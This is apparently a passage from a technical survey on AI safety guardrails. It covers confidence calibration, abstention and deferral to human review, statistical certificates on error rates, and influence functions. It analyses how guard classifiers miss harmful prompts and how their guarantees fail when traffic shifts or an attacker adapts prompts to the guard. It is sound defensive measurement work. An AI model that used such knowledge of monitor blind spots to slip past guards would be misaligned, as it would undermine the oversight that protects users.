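If the same team also reviews blocked prompts, the operator needs probabilities again. An allowed prompt with $p = 0.03$ has an expected loss of 3, and a blocked one with $p = 0.60$ has an expected loss of 2, so the allowed prompt should be reviewed first. Ranking the prompts within each group wouldn't show this, because it doesn't compare prompts across groups. The operator needs either calibrated scores or a labelled sample large enough to test different ways of splitting the review budget between the groups.

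### The distance from a perfect selective classifier

A perfect selective classifier acts on every correct decision before it acts on any wrong one. If its overall accuracy is $a$, its accuracy at coverage $c$ is

$$\overline{\mathrm{acc}}(a,c) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \le a \\ a/c & \text{if } c > a \end{cases}$$

A guard that is right 90% of the time could therefore act on 90% of its inputs without an error. At 95% coverage, it would have to act on some wrong decisions, and its accuracy would fall to 0.90 / 0.95, or 94.7%. Rabanser and Papernot define the selective classification gap, $\Delta(c)$, as this ideal accuracy minus the real classifier's accuracy at the same coverage.

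The imaginary Guard A, whose confidence never varies, is still 90% accurate at 80% coverage, which leaves a gap of 10 percentage points from perfect ordering. The imaginary Guard B orders its decisions perfectly, so its gap is zero at every coverage. Integrating the gap over all coverage levels gives the excess AURC, the part of the area under the risk-coverage curve that better ordering could remove. Guard A's excess AURC is about 0.095.

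Rabanser and Papernot bound the gap by a sum of five terms:

$$\Delta(c) \le \varepsilon_{\text{Bayes}} + \varepsilon_{\text{approx}} + \varepsilon_{\text{rank}} + \varepsilon_{\text{stat}} + \varepsilon_{\text{misc}}$$

The Bayes term is the error that even the best possible classifier would make, because the text doesn't determine the label. "How much of this medicine is too much?" may come from a careful parent or from someone planning self-harm. If 30% of such prompts are labeled "unsafe", a classifier given only the text must be wrong on at least 30% of them. Rabanser and Papernot recommend repeated labels and training losses that tolerate label noise. These help when annotators have made mistakes, but a truly ambiguous prompt stays ambiguous unless the guard is given more context, such as the earlier conversation. Sending ambiguous prompts to review also reduces the term, since it counts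 only the inputs on which the system acts.

Approximation error arises when the text does determine the label but the guard is too weak to infer it. For example, a small encoder that has learned to treat "kill" as a warning sign may block a question about how to kill a computer process. The remedies are a larger model, better pre-training, more varied training data, or distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one. However, pre-training and strong data augmentation have sometimes made selective classification worse.

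The paper's formula for this term works poorly for guardrails, though. It takes the difference between the probability that the decision is right and the probability that the label is 1. If 1 means "unsafe" and a prompt has a 2% chance of being harmful, a correct "safe" decision contributes 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96. On mostly benign traffic, the term would be close to 1 even for an excellent guard. Operators can use the decomposition as a list of causes to check, but the terms are unlikely to add up to a useful estimate.

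Ranking error is the accuracy lost by acting on the wrong inputs. Suppose a guard is right on 90 of 100 prompts and acts on the 80 with the highest confidence, of which it gets 4 wrong, for an accuracy of 95%. A better ordering would have selected 80 of the 90 correct decisions and given 100% accuracy, so the ranking error is 5 points, assuming none of the prompts is ambiguous. Confident misses contribute to this error. Monotone recalibration does not change it, so reducing it requires new information, which can come from averaging several separately trained models or from training a model on the guard's internal features to predict whether its decision is right.

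Rabanser and Papernot compared some of these remedies on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, using three image classifiers of increasing size. Temperature scaling consistently improved ECE but left the gap largely unchanged. A training method that relabels uncertain examples narrowed the gap slightly, and an ensemble of five networks narrowed it the most. An operator could run an ensemble of guards, but this would take several times as much computation. The ensemble may also help less if its guards were all trained on the same public safety datasets and make the same mistakes.

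The statistical term is the error that comes from setting and checking the threshold on a limited sample. If a threshold gives 80% coverage on 100 validation prompts, the true coverage can easily be 4 points higher or lower. With 1,000 prompts, the typical error falls to 1.3 points. For misses, the sample size that matters is the number of harmful prompts, which is much smaller than the full dataset. The 15 confident misses among 100 harmful prompts in the earlier example are compatible with a true rate from about 8% to 22%. More validation data shrinks this term, and a guardrail operator mostly needs more harmful examples.

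The remaining term covers practical imperfections such as incomplete training, tied scores and distribution shift, for instance from chat messages to tool outputs. Rabanser and Papernot suggest countering shift by adapting the model to the new data or giving more weight to training examples that resemble it. In their tests, the gap widened as they corrupted images more severely and when a cancer detector received scans from a different hospital system.

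The main experiments used images and synthetic data, not guardrails. The theory also weights every error equally. A guard could come close to the perfect curve and still have a high total loss if its few errors are misses with a loss of 100 each. Rabanser and Papernot also warn that abstentions can affect some groups of people more than others.

### UniGuard and the coverage that did not carry over

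Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UNIGUARD*, tested a guard's deferral on kinds of input it had not seen in training. They started from the smallest Qwen3Guard model and 1,000 public safety cases. A generator model rewrote each case in several forms, including conversations, logs of an agent using tools and logs of several agents working together. They trained the guard's confidence using the fact that its verdict should be the same on every form of a case.

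For each input, their calibration loss compares the guard's confidence $c$ with a reliability estimate $r$, the average probability that the guard gives to the correct label on other forms of the same case. The penalty is

$$0.2\,\max(0,\; c - r - 0.05)^2 + 0.1\,\max(0,\; r - c - 0.05)^2$$

If the guard is 95% confident but its reliability $r$ is 0.60, the penalty is 0.2 × 0.30², or 0.018. If it is 60% confident and $r$ is 0.95, the penalty is 0.009. The penalty for overconfidence is twice as large because an overconfident guard acts on cases that an underconfident one would send to review. Each training batch held two forms of a case, so the estimate of $r$ came from a single comparison.

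To test deferral, Pham and colleagues used development data to choose a confidence threshold that maximised F1 while keeping coverage at 80% or more. They did this separately for the guard trained with the calibration loss and a version trained without it, then applied the thresholds to three new benchmarks. ATBench contains long records of agents using tools, and in the other two, the guard must apply a written policy. Selective F1 is F1 on the inputs that the guard accepted.

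| Benchmark | Calibration loss | F1 on all inputs | ECE | Selective F1 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench | No | 66.0 | 0.264 | 87.5 | 34.1% |
| ATBench | Yes | 66.4 | 0.079 | 75.0 | 73.3% |
| PolicyGuardBench | No | 66.8 | 0.381 | 79.9 | 41.9% |
| PolicyGuardBench | Yes | 64.8 | 0.100 | 67.2 | 78.4% |
| DynaBench | No | 74.8 | 0.254 | 85.4 | 40.7% |
| DynaBench | Yes | 74.9 | 0.059 | 82.3 | 75.9% |

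The version without the calibration loss has the higher selective F1 in every comparison, but it achieves this by handling fewer cases. It would send 659 of every 1,000 ATBench records to reviewers, compared with 267 for the calibrated version. Selective F1 is calculated only on the accepted records, so it leaves out every harmful record among those 659. A guard could therefore score 100 by acting on ten obvious cases out of 1,000 and deferring the rest.

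The operator also asked for 80% coverage and got 34%. One plausible reason is that an overconfident guard scores nearly all familiar inputs close to 1, so a threshold that accepts 80% of them must also be very close to 1. A small loss of confidence on an unfamiliar format then puts most inputs below the threshold. Temperature scaling could not have fixed this, because a threshold chosen again on the rescaled scores would accept the same test inputs. The calibration loss must have changed how scores on new formats compare with scores on familiar ones.

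Even the calibrated version fell short of 80% on all three benchmarks. On PolicyGuardBench, sending more than a fifth of the inputs to review raised its F1 by only 2.4 points. These results also don't show which version ranks its decisions better. Testing that would require comparing them at equal coverage, for instance by raising the calibrated guard's threshold until it also accepted 34% of ATBench.

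### System One models in online moderation

*Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) studied abstention with two models, Jev and Laya. System One models take written instructions and examples as an LLM does, but return a choice with a confidence value instead of text. The models had to pick the exact rule broken by each comment from six large Reddit communities, or "no rules broken". This is harder than labelling a comment safe or unsafe, and naming the wrong rule counts as an error even if the comment broke a different one.

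In the best of six set-ups, Jev's choices were right 69.5% of the time. When it acted only on decisions with confidence of 0.8 or more, it covered 48.7% of the cases and was right on 84.5% of those. Its accuracy on the deferred cases was therefore about 55%, so the confidence did separate easier comments from harder ones. But about a quarter of all its errors were among the accepted decisions. If confidence had ranked every correct decision above every wrong one, the accepted decisions would have contained no errors, because 69.5% of all decisions were correct and only 48.7% were accepted.

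Jev's results on other datasets show how little a fixed threshold promises:

| Dataset | Correct overall | Coverage at 0.8 | Correct among accepted | AUROC for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit rules, wider test set | 53.6% | 41.0% | 67.6% | 0.663 |
| HateModerate (Facebook policy) | 51.0% | 35.5% | 75.8% | 0.749 |
| HateXplain (offensive posts) | 66.1% | 48.3% | 74.9% | 0.628 |
| OLID (offensive tweets) | 73.5% | 54.6% | 85.5% | 0.718 |
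| ModerationBench (safe or unsafe) | 86.7% | 71.9% | 94.3% | 0.823 |

Abstention helped in every row. However, accuracy among the accepted decisions is below 80% on three of the five datasets, and it would be at least 80% on all five if the confidence values were calibrated. An operator who applied Chow's rule to these confidence values would act on too many decisions in those three datasets.

ModerationBench, a set of posts from the social network Bluesky, comes closest to a guardrail's task. Jev's accuracy there is 94.3% on about 2,650 accepted posts, which means about 150 errors. Accuracy counts safe posts flagged as unsafe together with unsafe posts missed, so anywhere from none to all of these errors could be misses. The full dataset contains 1,105 unsafe posts.

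Laya's confidence was close to useless for choosing which decisions to act on. On the six Reddit communities, its AUROC for telling right decisions from wrong ones ranged from 0.489 to 0.598. In one set-up, its average confidence was 22.1% when it was right and 22.2% when it was wrong. On ModerationBench, abstaining lowered its accuracy from 66.0% on all posts to 63.4% on those that cleared the threshold. Laya was also underconfident on the Reddit comments, by 7 to 21 points. Recalibration could correct that, but reviewers would still receive an almost random selection of cases.

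When Jev had only the written Reddit rules, its confident decisions covered 34.4% of comments and were 70.8% accurate. Adding the five most similar past comments, with the moderators' decisions, raised coverage to 46.6% and accuracy to 81.2%. Jev's AUROC for errors rose only from 0.664 to 0.692, so most of the improvement probably came from better decisions rather than from confidence that better separated right decisions from wrong ones.

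### Low selective risk with the misses still there

None of these tests separates misses from wrongful blocks among the accepted decisions, which can hide a large difference in their costs. In the earlier example of 10,000 prompts, the guard's selective risk is about 0.6%, and only 15 of its 55 confident errors are misses. At the costs used above, those 15 misses account for 1,500 of the total cost of 2,085, while the 40 wrongful blocks account for 200 and the 385 reviews for 385.

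An operator who wanted a lower selective risk could send all 100 confident blocks to review. This would follow Chow's rule, because only 60% of those blocks are correct, which is below the rule's 80% threshold. The total loss falls by 100 and selective risk falls to 15 / 9,515, or 0.16%, but the guard still lets through the same 15 harmful prompts.

The operator's chance of catching these 15 misses depends on how high their risk scores rank among the 9,515 confident "safe" decisions. Suppose 10 of them are among the 600 decisions with the highest scores. Reviewing those 600 costs 600 and prevents 10 misses that would have cost 1,000. The share of harm that gets through drops from 15% to 5%.

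If the misses were instead spread evenly, any 600 of these prompts would contain about one miss. Reviewing them would still cost 600 but prevent only about 95 in expected harm. The guard could be perfectly calibrated, giving each prompt a 0.16% probability of harm, and Chow's rule would correctly allow them all. Catching the 15 harmful prompts would require either a score that ranks them above the benign ones or a review that costs less than 0.16 per prompt.

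## Can the error rate among accepted decisions be guaranteed?

A labelled sample can put an upper limit on the error rate of the decisions a guardrail acts on. Unlike Chow's rule, this works even if the guard's scores are badly calibrated. The operator fixes a confidence threshold, draws decisions at random from those above it, and has people check them. Suppose they find $E$ errors among $n$ decisions. The upper limit $U$ is the error rate at which a sample with so few errors would have only a small chance $\delta$, commonly 0.05, of turning up:

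$$\sum_{i=0}^{E}\binom{n}{i}U^i(1-U)^{n-i}=\delta$$

This is the exact binomial bound, also known as the Clopper-Pearson bound after the two statisticians who published it in 1934. It holds with 95% confidence when $\delta = 0.05$, meaning that an operator who repeated the whole exercise on fresh samples would get a limit below the true error rate at most 5% of the time. (This statistical confidence has nothing to do with the guard's own confidence.)

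With no errors, the sum reduces to $(1-U)^n = 0.05$. For a limit of 1%, $n = \ln 0.05 / \ln 0.99 = 298.1$, so the operator needs 299 labelled decisions. Each error found raises the number:

| Errors found | Labels needed to claim below 1% | Labels needed to claim below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 628 | 6,294 |

These are minimums, and a good guard can easily fail to reach them. A guard with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the 1% target, has only a 22% chance of making 299 decisions without an error.

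### Missed harm needs harmful examples

A guard can miss a lot of harm even when the error rate among its accepted decisions is low, as the example of 10,000 prompts showed. The share of harm it misses is a rate among harmful prompts, so an operator must bound it with a sample of harmful prompts. To show that a guard confidently passes fewer than 5% of them, the operator needs 59 harmful examples with no confident misses. For 1%, the number is again 299.

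Such examples are rare in ordinary traffic. If 1 prompt in 100 is harmful, as in the earlier example, people would have to label about 5,900 random prompts to find 59 harmful ones, and about 29,900 to find 299. Searching only blocked prompts would be quicker, but it would miss the harmful prompts that the guard let through. Public benchmarks and red-team collections supply harmful prompts with less effort, but a bound computed on them holds only for their mix of attacks, which may differ from what the operator's users send.

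### Choosing the threshold on the same labels

The exact bound assumes that the operator fixed the threshold before looking at the labels. Most operators would rather try many thresholds and keep the lowest one that passes, because it gives the highest coverage. Suppose 20 candidate thresholds all have true error rates slightly above 1%, and each has up to a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the tests were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be up to $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. In practice the tests share most of their data, so the chance is lower, but it can still be well above 5%.

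The simplest fix is to choose the threshold on one sample and compute the bound on another. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) instead uses a single sample and makes each test stricter. Its procedure, selection with guaranteed risk, sorts $m$ labelled examples by confidence and runs a binary search for the lowest threshold that passes. The search takes $k = \lceil \log_2 m \rceil$ steps, and each step computes the exact bound at level $\delta/k$, so the chances of failure add up to at most $\delta$. With 5,000 examples, $k$ is 13, and a threshold with no errors among its accepted examples must accept at least 554 of them to pass a 1% target, compared with 299 for a single test.

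On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Geifman and El-Yaniv applied this method to a classifier with 93.5% accuracy. They asked for an error rate of at most 1% with 99.9% confidence. The resulting threshold accepted 78.6% of the test images, with an error rate of 0.92% among them. A weakness of the proof is that it treats each threshold as fixed in advance, although the search picks the next threshold after testing the last one on the same labels.

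In *Learn then Test*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021) avoid this by listing the candidate thresholds in advance and testing, for each one, the hypothesis that its error rate exceeds the target $\alpha$. The p-value is the chance of seeing so few errors if the error rate were exactly $\alpha$, which is the binomial sum above with $\alpha$ in place of $U$. With 1,000 candidates, the Bonferroni correction requires a p-value below $\delta/1000$. For a 1% target, a threshold with no errors among its accepted examples then needs at least 986 such examples to pass.

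Fixed-sequence testing can check several thresholds without making each test stricter. The operator starts at the strictest threshold, works downwards, tests each one at the full level $\delta$, and stops at the first failure. An unsafe threshold can be certified only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes its test, which happens with probability at most $\delta$. A threshold that accepts fewer than 299 labelled examples cannot pass a 1% target at 95% confidence, so a search that starts at such a threshold stops immediately and certifies nothing.

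Learn-then-Test also works when a stricter threshold makes accuracy worse, as it did for the moderation model Laya on ModerationBench. It can control several error rates at once. For example, an operator could search over pairs of thresholds, one for passes and one for blocks, and certify a pair only if the error rate meets its target for both labels.

### An average guarantee for fewer labels

Conformal risk control needs fewer labels because it offers a weaker guarantee. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, bound the average loss on the next input. The loss can be at most $B$, and it must never rise as the rule becomes stricter. If $\hat R_n(\lambda)$ is the average loss on $n$ labelled examples at strictness $\lambda$, the operator picks the least strict setting that satisfies

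$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat R_n(\lambda)+\frac{B}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

The second term allows for the worst possible loss on the next input. To control missed harm, the operator calibrates on harmful prompts and counts each miss, meaning a harmful prompt the guard passes automatically, as a loss of 1. The condition becomes (misses + 1) / ($n$ + 1) ≤ $\alpha$. For a 1% target, 99 harmful prompts without a miss are enough, while the exact bound requires 299.

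*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook, explains that the average runs over both the calibration data and the next input. Suppose many teams each collect 99 harmful prompts and automatically pass only prompts whose risk score is lower than all 99. The teams' true miss rates average 1%, but 37% of the teams have a rate above 1%, and 14% have a rate above 2%. No team can tell from its own calibration data whether its rate is above the average.

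Conformal risk control requires a loss that never rises as the threshold rises. Selective risk, the error rate among accepted decisions, does not meet this condition, because raising the threshold changes the number of accepted decisions as well as the number of errors. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without the condition the average loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever the target. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) replaces the condition with a stability requirement. Roughly, leaving one example out of the calibration data must not change the chosen setting in a way that raises the loss much. A simpler alternative is to measure confident errors as a share of all inputs, accepted or not, because this share cannot rise as the threshold rises.

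| Method | Guarantee | What it covers | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial bound | Holds with probability of at least 1 − δ | Error rate at one threshold fixed in advance | Independent draws from the same traffic |
| Selection with guaranteed risk | Holds with probability of at least 1 − δ | Error rate among accepted decisions, after a search | Independent draws from the same traffic |
| Learn-then-Test | Holds with probability of at least 1 − δ for all certified thresholds together | One or several error rates | Independent draws from the same traffic |
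| Conformal risk control | Holds on average over calibration samples and next inputs | A loss that cannot rise as the rule becomes stricter | Exchangeable |

Data are exchangeable if the next input could swap places with any calibration example without changing the probabilities. Independent draws from the same traffic always meet this condition. An attacker who studies the guard and then writes new prompts breaks it, and *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) notes that practical data may violate it. All four guarantees also cover all inputs pooled together unless the operator sets up separate groups, so a guard can meet its overall target while failing badly on one policy category.

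### When finite data can produce a certificate

Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, study how often a certificate can be obtained at all when every group needs its own. A group might be a software tool, a policy category or a set of patients. For $J$ groups, they test each at level $\delta/J$, so that all the certificates hold together with probability of at least $1-\delta$. Let $e^*$ be the largest number of errors at which a group with $n$ accepted labels still passes. If the group's true error rate is $r$, its chance of getting a certificate, which they call availability, is

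$$\pi = \sum_{i=0}^{e^*}\binom{n}{i}r^i(1-r)^{n-i}$$

Suppose the target is an error rate of at most 10%, the true rate is 5% and $\delta$ is 0.05. With one group and 179 accepted labels, the test allows up to 11 errors, and a classifier with a 5% error rate stays within that limit about 80% of the time. More groups require more labels for the same 80% chance:

| Groups | Accepted labels per group | Total |
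|---|---|---|
| 1 | 179 | 179 |
| 5 | 287 | 1,435 |
| 50 | 450 | 22,500 |
| 500 | 600 | 300,000 |

The number of labels needed per group grows slowly as groups are added, and Priye and colleagues call the number of groups the milder constraint. The total number of labels, which the operator pays for, grows much faster. The distance between the true error rate and the target matters even more. If the true rate is 9% instead of 5%, each of the 50 groups needs 13,407 accepted labels instead of 450. By the same formula, the guard with a true error rate of 0.5% and a target of 1% needs about 1,900 labels for an 80% chance of a certificate, more than six times the minimum of 299.

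An operator can merge groups to save labels. Priye and colleagues wrote an algorithm that looks for the merger with the highest expected coverage under certificates. In simulations where the algorithm was given the true error rates, it raised average coverage by 15.7 percentage points compared with giving each merged group a similar amount of data. When it had to estimate those rates, the gain shrank to 0.5 points, because it picked mergers that looked good by chance. Building candidate mergers on one half of the planning data and choosing among them on the other half raised the gain to 6.0 points. Compared with merging groups in random order, though, the average gain was only 2.1 points and the median was zero. None of these methods helped much when the reliability score ranked decisions poorly.

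Merged groups may also no longer correspond to meaningful categories. An operator who must provide a guarantee for each policy category cannot merge categories just because their error rates are similar. However, on a dataset of requests to a home assistant, keeping 18 named scenarios separate lowered certified coverage by 17 to 25 points, and on average fewer than six of the 18 received any certificate.

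Priye and colleagues tested one moderation task, in which a simple classifier proposed blocking toxic comments from the Civil Comments dataset. At a target of 90% correct blocks, certificates covered 97% of the proposed blocks with one group and 85% with five. The target was loose, and about half the comments in the source data were toxic. The test also left out every comment the classifier labeled harmless, so it does not measure how much toxicity the classifier missed. On a harder task, in which an LLM chose software calls, coverage at the same target was 17% with one group.

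### Targets that more labels cannot reach

Some targets are out of reach at the desired coverage however many labels the operator collects. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the minimum share of inputs on which a system must abstain. If its error rate on all inputs is $\mu$ and the target $\alpha$ is lower, that share is

$$\frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

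A guard that is wrong on 10% of inputs must abstain on at least 9.1% of all inputs to reach a 1% error rate on the rest. A perfect selective classifier achieves this minimum, but a guard whose confidence ranks errors imperfectly must abstain on more.

Kotte tested 716 combinations of LLM, dataset, reliability score and target error rate (5% to 20%). The tasks included extracting names from text and answering questions, but not moderation. Between 51 and 80 combinations received a certificate, depending on the statistical bound. In the main run, no certified combination exceeded its target on the test data. Despite the paper's title, its guarantee is a high-probability one that comes from fixed-sequence testing, as in Learn-then-Test.

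The choice of bound matters a great deal when errors are rare. Hoeffding's inequality, the loosest of Kotte's three bounds at strict targets, does not account for how little the outcomes vary. After 299 decisions without an error, Kotte's version of it puts the 95% upper limit on the error rate at 7.9%, while the exact binomial bound puts it at 1%. An operator who scores each decision as right or wrong should use the exact bound.

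### Cascades of several stages

Many systems send uncertain cases from a small guard to a larger one, and either guard can accept a wrong decision. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures each stage's accepted errors as a share of all inputs to the system. If a stage accepts 10 of the system's 100 inputs and gets 2 of those wrong, its own error rate is 20%, but it adds 2 percentage points to the system's error rate. At most one stage accepts each input, so the stages' contributions sum to the system's total.

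The operator divides the error budget among the stages and checks each stage on separate labelled data. A stage with $m$ accepted errors among $n$ inputs passes if $(m+1)/(n+1)$ is no more than its share of the budget. If any stage fails, the system uses a fallback chosen in advance. The guarantee holds on average, as in ordinary conformal risk control.

Sun and colleagues tested a cascade of three LLMs on three question-answering benchmarks, with 318 to 384 certification examples per stage. With a total budget of 45%, every stage passed on all three benchmarks. The smallest budgets that passed were 30%, 35% and 40%, depending on the benchmark. One run failed because the last stage used 3.12%, above its allowance of 3.07%, even though the stages' combined figure was 18.2%, well within the total budget of 25%. An operator can use the stage-by-stage check to see which model to fix, but the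 check rejects some cascades that a single overall check would accept. On all three benchmarks, the middle model alone was more accurate than the certified cascade and cheaper to run.

No guardrail operator could accept error budgets like these. If a total budget of 0.1% were split equally among three stages, each stage would need at least 2,999 labelled inputs with no accepted errors, while a single check of the whole system would need 999. The guarantee also counts fallback answers as error-free, so if a guard allows the prompt as its last resort, the guarantee does not cover the harm that passes at that point.

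### Certificates after the traffic changes

All these certificates apply to the traffic that supplied the labels. Priye and colleagues used CLINC150, a dataset for intent classification (sorting requests to an assistant by what the user wants), to test what happens after certification. The tests show how certificates fail, but their figures do not transfer to guardrails, because a mistake in this task only sends a request to the wrong place and nobody words requests to deceive the classifier.

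In one test, the share of out-of-scope requests, which match none of the known intents, rose from about 6% to 30%. The old thresholds had been set so that 90% of accepted decisions would be correct, but after the change only 75.3% were. Rebalancing the calibration data to match the new mix raised this to 93.5%, but coverage fell to 45.5%. The rebalancing used the true shares of in-scope and out-of-scope requests, which an operator would rarely know. With estimated shares, coverage was 68.7% and 86.7% of accepted decisions were correct, below the 90% target.

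Another test kept the requests the same but turned some confident correct decisions into errors, much as a new policy can change the right label for an old prompt. Reweighting cannot help here because it relies on differences between the old and new texts, and there are none. When 5% of the eligible decisions changed, fresh labels brought accuracy back to 91.3% with 51.7% coverage. When 10% changed, no run produced a certificate. Priye and colleagues also ran a monitor that labelled 5% of traffic. When 2.5% of decisions changed, it raised an alarm within 2,000 checks only 11.3% of the time.

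Similarly, Kotte found that thresholds set on one dataset missed the risk target in 14 of 16 transfers to another, and that adjusting them during use did not reduce that number. Conformal methods built for unknown shift can avoid such misses, but they may need labels for inputs on which the system abstained.

### Auditing confident "safe" decisions

For a guardrail in use, the exact bound is most useful for regularly auditing the prompts that the guard confidently passes. The operator fixes the threshold, the target and the sample size, then draws a random sample from all confident "safe" decisions. Reviewers label the sampled prompts without seeing the guard's verdict. Reviewing the passed prompts with the highest risk scores may find more misses per hour, but those prompts are not a random sample, so they cannot be used to bound the error rate among the rest.

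A team that wants to claim an error rate below 0.1% needs at least 2,995 labels, or about 100 a day for a month. The guard in the earlier example would not support that claim. Of its 9,515 confident "safe" decisions per 10,000 prompts, 15 are wrong, so a sample of 2,995 would contain about 5 misses. With 5 misses, the exact upper limit is 0.35%, or about 33 missed harmful prompts per 10,000 prompts.

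The team can turn this into a limit on the share of harmful prompts the guard misses if it also reviews the blocked and low-confidence prompts. These make up 485 of every 10,000 prompts, and 85 of them are harmful. With the error rate limited to 0.35%, the 9,515 prompts the guard confidently passes include at most about 33 harmful ones. The guard therefore misses at most about 28% of the 118 harmful prompts. The best estimate is about 16%, close to the true 15%. The 28% limit is approximate because it treats the 85 as exact, and reviewers' mistakes would loosen it. If reviewers recognise only 80% of the misses they see, the limit on the error rate rises from 0.35% to 0.44%.

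Repeated audits need the same correction as repeated thresholds. For 95% confidence that all 12 monthly claims of an error rate below 1% are true, each audit needs 546 labeled decisions with no errors, instead of 299.

Daily samples can also give an early warning. At the normal error rate, a daily sample of 100 labels includes a miss about once every six days. In the organised attack described earlier, with 10% of traffic harmful, about 1.7% of confident "safe" decisions are wrong, so the first day's 100 labels have an 82% chance of including at least one miss. Two or three misses in one day would be a strong sign that the old certificate no longer applies.

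## What can influence functions reveal about a confident decision?

Two decisions can have the same confidence but rest on very different amounts of evidence. A guard may give a prompt a 90% probability of being safe after training on thousands of similar prompts, or after training on twenty. Thresholds and recalibration treat the two decisions alike because they use only the score. An influence function connects a decision to its training data by estimating how the guard's output for one input would change if a particular training example had been given more or less weight, or left out.

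Deleting a training example, retraining the guard and comparing the outputs directly measures that example's effect on a decision. This takes one retraining per example, which *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) calls typically infeasible. Influence functions estimate the effect without retraining. They date from 1970s robust statistics, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted them to machine learning.

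### From a reweighted loss to a changed output

Training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that minimise the average loss over $n$ examples. Suppose the developer gives one example $z$ a small extra weight $\varepsilon$. The best parameters become

$$\hat\theta(\varepsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \left\{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(z_i,\theta) + \varepsilon\,\ell(z,\theta)\right\}$$

At a minimum the gradient is zero. Writing $L$ for the average loss, this means

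$$\nabla L(\hat\theta(\varepsilon)) + \varepsilon\,\nabla \ell(z,\hat\theta(\varepsilon)) = 0$$

Differentiating with respect to $\varepsilon$ and setting $\varepsilon = 0$ shows how fast the parameters move:

$$\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z,\hat\theta)$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $L$. Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, derive the effect on the loss of another example by applying the chain rule. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) gives the same argument for any quantity $f$ that the model produces. An example normally has weight $1/n$, so removing it corresponds to $\varepsilon = -1/n$, and the estimated change in $f$ is

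$$\delta_z \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z,\hat\theta)$$

The gradient of the training loss, on the right, gives the direction the example pulls the parameters. The inverse Hessian accounts for how strongly the rest of the data constrains them. The gradient of $f$ converts the resulting movement into a change in the output. The derivation requires a strongly convex loss, which has a single bowl-shaped minimum. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights meets this condition, but deep networks do not.

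### A guard with one parameter

For example, a guard might have a single parameter $\theta$ for prompts containing the phrase "for my novel". For these prompts, the logit difference $d$ between "unsafe" and "safe" equals $\theta$, and the risk score is $\sigma(\theta)$. The training data has 20 such prompts, 18 labelled safe and 2 unsafe. The best-fitting risk score is 0.1, so $\theta = \ln(2/18) \approx -2.197$, and the guard assigns the label "safe" with confidence 0.9 to every new prompt that contains the phrase.

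The gradient of the loss is the risk score minus the label (1 for unsafe, 0 for safe). It is 0.1 for each safe example and −0.9 for each unsafe one. The Hessian is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The estimated change in $d$ from removing a safe example is therefore 0.1 / (20 × 0.09), or about 0.056, and from removing an unsafe one −0.9 / (20 × 0.09), or −0.5. The model is simple enough to check these estimates by refitting it:

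| Examples removed | Estimated change in $d$ | Actual change in $d$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 safe | +0.056 | +0.057 |
| 1 unsafe | −0.50 | −0.69 |
| 17 safe | +0.94 | +2.89 |

The influence estimate is excellent for a typical example and mediocre for an unusual one. For 17 examples together, it is off by a factor of three and fails to predict that removing them would flip the decision. Their removal would leave 1 safe and 2 unsafe examples, giving a risk score of 0.67. The estimate is local because it extends the slope at the trained parameters in a straight line, while the true curve bends.

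### A version without the Hessian

A guard with a billion parameters has a Hessian with a billion rows and a billion columns, which nobody can invert exactly. Pruthi and colleagues (2020) avoided it with a method called TracIn, which follows the training run instead. A training step on example $z$ with learning rate $\eta$ moves the parameters by $-\eta\,\nabla \ell(z)$, so it changes $f$ by about $-\eta\,\nabla f \cdot \nabla \ell(z)$. TracIn adds up these products, without the minus sign, over saved checkpoints of the model:

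$$\text{TracIn}(z) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\eta_t\,\nabla f(\theta_t)\cdot\nabla \ell(z,\theta_t)$$

If $f$ is the loss on a test input, a positive score means that training on $z$ lowered that loss. A common variant uses only the final checkpoint, and another divides by the gradients' lengths to get their cosine similarity.

Without the Hessian, the score doesn't reflect how much other evidence there is. Suppose the imaginary guard has a separate parameter for the phrase "in Python", which occurs in 2,000 training prompts, 1,800 safe and 200 unsafe. The confidence is again 0.9. At the final checkpoint, each safe "in Python" example has a gradient product of 0.1 with $d$, the same as a safe "for my novel" example, but the influence function gives it an effect of 0.00056, which is a hundredth as large. An operator who wants to know how much data supports a decision needs the Hessian or some substitute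 for it.

### Measuring a decision whose true label is unknown

Influence studies usually take $f$ to be the loss on a test example, which requires the true label. An operator deciding whether to trust a guard's decision doesn't have that label. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) computes the loss against the model's own predicted label instead. Taking $f$ to be the probability or the logit difference $d$ also avoids the need for a true label.

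For confident decisions, this choice matters a great deal. If $r = \sigma(d)$ is the risk score, then

$$\nabla r = r(1-r)\,\nabla d$$

The factor $r(1-r)$ is 0.25 at a confidence of 0.5, 0.09 at 0.9 and 0.0099 at 0.99. A training example that would shift $d$ by 0.5 therefore shifts the probability by about 0.125 at a confidence of 0.5, but by only about 0.005 at 0.99. The loss against the predicted label has a similar problem, because its gradient contains the factor $1-c$, where $c$ is the confidence. On either scale, the most confident decisions look as if no training example had affected them. The shape of the softmax function causes this, whether the evidence is strong or weak. The gradient of $d$ has no such factor, so $d$ is better for comparing decisions.

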